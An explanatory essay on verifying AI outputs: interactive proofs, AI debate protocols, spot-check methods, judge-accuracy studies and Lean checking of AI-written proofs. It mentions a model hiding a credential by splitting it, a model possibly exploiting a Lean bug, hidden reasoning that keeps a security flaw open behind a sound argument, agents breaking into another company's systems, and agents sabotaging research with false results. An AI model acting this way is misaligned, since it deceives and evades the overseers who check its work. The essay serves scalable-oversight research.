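In an interactive proof, the verifier questions a prover instead of reading a finished proof. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum 2017, first presented in 2008) describes one in which the verifier is a weak computer that hands work to the prover, a powerful but untrusted computer.

The protocol works through the circuit from the output back to the input. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that if a value in one layer is wrong, some value in the layer that feeds it must be wrong too. A prover that gives a false output must therefore make a false claim about each earlier layer, and finally about the input, which the verifier has. A layer may hold billions of values, so the verifier doesn't read them. Instead, at each layer, a procedure called sum-check reduces the prover's claim to a claim about a polynomial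 at a random point.

For example, suppose the prover claims that f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy sums to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the cases for y and sends the result, g(x) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 23. The prover sends h(y) = f(4, y) = 7y + 8, and the verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
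3. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, and checks that h(5) and f(4, 5) are both 43.

A prover who claims 12 has to send a false g in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false g matches the true one for at most one value of x. If the verifier picks x at random from a million values, the prover will almost certainly have to defend another false claim in the next step. The same reasoning applies to each later step, and the last check exposes any claim that is still false. With 40 variables the sum has about a trillion terms, but the procedure takes only 40 rounds.

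For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and depth d, the verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S, and the prover's time is polynomial in S. If a circuit has a trillion gates in 100 layers, log₂ S is about 40, and the verifier can do far less work than evaluating the circuit would take. If the same trillion gates form a single chain, d is a trillion and the verifier saves no work. The protocol is therefore more useful for wide, shallow computations than for long serial ones.

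One way around this is to use a later protocol, cited by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose verifier needs time of about the square of the memory the computation uses, multiplied by a small factor that depends on the computation's length. This suits long computations that use little memory, such as repeated squaring. The other way is to accept a guarantee that holds only against provers who cannot break certain cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues describe such a scheme for any computation of t steps. The verifier's time depends on log t, which is again about 40 for a trillion steps.

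A forward pass is wide and shallow, so it fits the original protocol well. Neural networks calculate with rounded numbers, and *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) extends the protocol to approximate arithmetic. A customer could in principle use such a proof to confirm that a company ran a particular model on a particular input, but not that the model's answer was true or safe.

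### Debate in place of proof

All these methods need a precise definition of a correct step. No formula can determine whether a contract clause is fair or a study has a serious flaw, so a person has to judge. Theorists model this person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about interactive proofs and the PCP theorem fail when a computation can query an arbitrary oracle. This is why some safety researchers turned to methods that use two competing AI systems.

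*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game, in which two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who said the most useful true things, and training rewards each system for winning. The method relies on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The debate follows a single line of argument. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might suggest Alaska and Bob might reply with Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't see every advantage of every destination, but if both debaters choose their best arguments, the outcome of this line is evidence of how the others would have ended.

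A judge can also settle a dispute about a long chain of steps by checking just one of them. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a million-step calculation. Alice states what the calculation looks like after 500,000 steps, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The calculation must always give the same result when repeated, because otherwise Alice and Bob could honestly disagree about the state at the halfway point.

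In theory, a judge with polynomial time can use debate to settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

### Debaters with limited computing power

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out all T steps of an argument, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each debater's work is proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

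People often disagree, so another version treats each judgement as a probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate.

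Here the number of judgements grows with K², where K measures how much the final result can shift when the probabilities behind the human answers shift slightly. The method therefore saves work only if K is well below √T, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, K must be well below 1,000. A chain in which everything depends on every step can have a K of about a million.

A constant number of opinions can still be very large. With the constants in the paper's protocol and K = 1, the judge would have to collect about 20 million opinions on the one disputed step, because the protocol has to detect a difference of one part in 600. A real system would use far fewer raters and be less precise, but the theorem would no longer apply to it.

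The guarantee also assumes that Alice can write out the whole argument in a form that people could check given enough time, and that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. People take part only during training. Once the system is in use, it accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Some arguments contain a mistake that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into sections and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows Alice is lying about some section. To find out which one, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in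 a reasonable time, so he has to guess and is nearly always wrong.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also arose on its own in earlier experiments. Writing arguments out in full avoids the problem, but the debaters then lose the advantage of examining only the disputed part.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a small claim, which a human judges.

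Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and both she and Bob know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false and rates the overall claim as false. Alice can pick a subclaim that is probably true, but Bob's estimate is then off by only 0.1. If she does the same one level down, it is off by 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

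This also makes some correct arguments lose. The theorem requires a correct argument to be stable, so that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong and the conclusion then has at most a 4% chance, the stability parameter ρ is 4. ρ is also 4 for a drug review in which two thirds of the studies find a benefit, because a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed.

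Long proofs are much less stable. If a claim is true only if both of its two subclaims are, ρ is 2 at that level, and a proof with a million steps takes 20 levels. The theorem then guarantees an honest prover an average reward of 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. Bob's computation grows with the inverse square of the error he allows, so making his error smaller than this reward would multiply his work by more than four trillion. His work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. The method looks better suited to weighing many pieces of evidence than to checking a proof that fails if any line is wrong.

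An early version of the paper used a wrong definition of stability in its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the mistake.

### A single prover with spot checks

Debate assumes that the two systems are about equally capable and that one of them has an incentive to be honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi try to do without a second system. No single-prover method can work for every computation that relies on human answers, because if the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

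Their method works if the result stays the same when a small share ε of the answers is wrong. The prover gives a mathematical proof that the result follows from the recorded answers, and the judge asks people to check a random sample of them. In one version, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, so a tolerance of 1% requires on the order of 100 checks, however many answers were recorded.

Chen and colleagues consider this tolerance natural, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer means little. They mention achieving it by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But their example task is a long legal contract, which cannot tolerate a 1% error rate if a single character can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same example in 2023 and pointed out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

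| Method | What the AI systems do | What the judge does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Argue for opposing answers | Judges one short line of argument | Lies are harder to tell than to refute |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | One writes out every step, and the other disputes one | Checks the disputed step | People could check the full argument, given time |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | One splits the claim, and the other gives probabilities | Judges a small claim at the end | A stable argument exists for the right answer |
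| Single prover (2026) | One proves that the result follows from recorded answers | Spot-checks the answers | A few wrong answers do not change the result |

### How well do judges do?

In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels, chosen by the debaters, from each picture of a handwritten digit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared what people believed before a debate with their final decision. It also tested consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer.

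| Test | Accuracy without the arguments | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 6 pixels, debate | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Classifier, 4 pixels, debate | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate on related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The people who judged debates improved by 16 points, which chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.028). The smaller improvement on related subtopics could easily be chance. Guessing between two debaters would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is still a weak basis for trusting a powerful system. Judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often.

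When weaker language models served as judges, accuracy improved significantly in some cases and fell in others. This matters because, under the theory, models would replace people for most judgements, as human time is expensive.

The best format may depend on the judge's ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models settle their differences step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. The paper suggests that strong judges learn from the conflict, while weak ones find it easier to check an agreed solution. These numbers come from one pair of models, because the judges in the other pair did not differ significantly in ability.

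*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including one about hidden flaws in code. For the same gap in skill between overseer and overseen, overseers succeeded most often in debate. But in all four games, they succeeded less often as the system they oversaw got stronger. So better debaters may not make up for a judge who falls further behind.

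### A proof that a computer can check

An overseer can verify a mathematical proof without debate if it is written in a formal language. In Lean, the most prominent of these languages, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The overseer has to trust the kernel and make sure that the theorem's statement means what they think it means, but they don't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

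OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest example so far. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reports that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

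The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. One person would need more than 3,000 years of full-time work to read all those tokens. Yet each agent wrote only about 41 tokens per second on average, slower than an ordinary chat service. At that speed, no chain of dependent tokens could be much longer than 13 million, or a ten-thousandth of the total. The work was impossible to follow mostly because there were so many agents.

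Until recently, translating a proof like this would have taken too long to be practical. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to translate the 166-page paper. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page, but it is thousands of times longer than 17 hours. The same article suggests using formal checks outside mathematics, for example to confirm that a set of security policies does not contradict itself.

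### Which statement did the computer check?

Lean cannot check whether a statement is the one people care about. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved the two in which the flow breaks down under a smooth outside force. A reader who knows only that a computer checked the proof might think it shows that the flow can break down without an outside force.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the main theorem, according to a Xena blog passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI had not said the code covered everything.

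The newest case is from December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports on six OpenAI papers about exotic spheres, four-dimensional spaces with the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof does not cover.

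The kernel can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent bug that affected Lean's soundness, its guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. A model under pressure to produce an accepted proof might find and use such a bug. Xena still considers Lean code valuable evidence, but recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written code. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run those tests on OpenAI's 722 papers.

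These problems are much smaller than the problem of reading 130 billion tokens. An expert may need hours or days to check a statement and its definitions, and several experts can do so independently.

### Correct, but not understood

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. According to 第一财经's Chinese report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they object that solutions are only a means to understanding, and that companies announce them too fast for anyone to work out which ideas are new. More true-or-false verdicts could even harm the field if nobody develops the ideas behind them.

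The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He says he knows a theorem is true only once he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with the declaration. He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that many people together can make sense of a proof that no individual can absorb. The classification of finite simple groups supports his argument. Babai and colleagues wrote in 1991 that its proof ran to an estimated 15,000 pages, and doubted that any one person had been able to check it all.

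More formal proofs will not automatically bring more understanding. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), all experienced with formal proofs, support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics. But they warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

A correct answer is sometimes enough for oversight. An engineer can use a proven bound without knowing the proof. But somebody has to decide what to prove, and that takes understanding. People can easily state formally that a program sorts a list, but nobody knows how to state formally that it does nothing its users would object to. If people understand less and less of what their systems produce, they will get worse at writing the statements that the checks depend on.

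### Harm that no single step reveals

Checking steps separately works only if every bad result contains a bad step. This wasn't true of the model that hid a login credential by splitting it in two. A contract can likewise contain a loophole created by two clauses that are each reasonable alone. A debater can point this out, but the judge then has to consider the clauses together, and perhaps much of the rest of the contract.

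The steps a checker sees may also not be the ones that led to an action. This doesn't matter for a theorem, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it, but it can matter a great deal for an action. Suppose a model recommends the order in which to fix ten security flaws. It could choose an order that leaves a particular flaw open for as long as possible, through reasoning it never writes down, and then write a sound argument for that order. Every step of the argument would pass the check. Debate offers some protection here, because an opponent could still argue that another order is better.

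A correct result also does not show how the agents behaved while they worked. Lean checked the Navier–Stokes proof, but not what the agents did in the 88 hours before it. For that, OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation. If agents broke into another company's systems to find an answer, as OpenAI's did in July, the answer could still pass every test.

Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written with colleagues at the UK's AISI and elsewhere, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The example is an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's work, for instance by reporting false results. The developer needs evidence for four claims:

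- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent does not become much less honest once it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The last claim limits where debate could be enough by itself. It could be enough for a research group if later experiments would expose an occasional false result, but not for a company that gives an agent permission to delete the only copy of a database.
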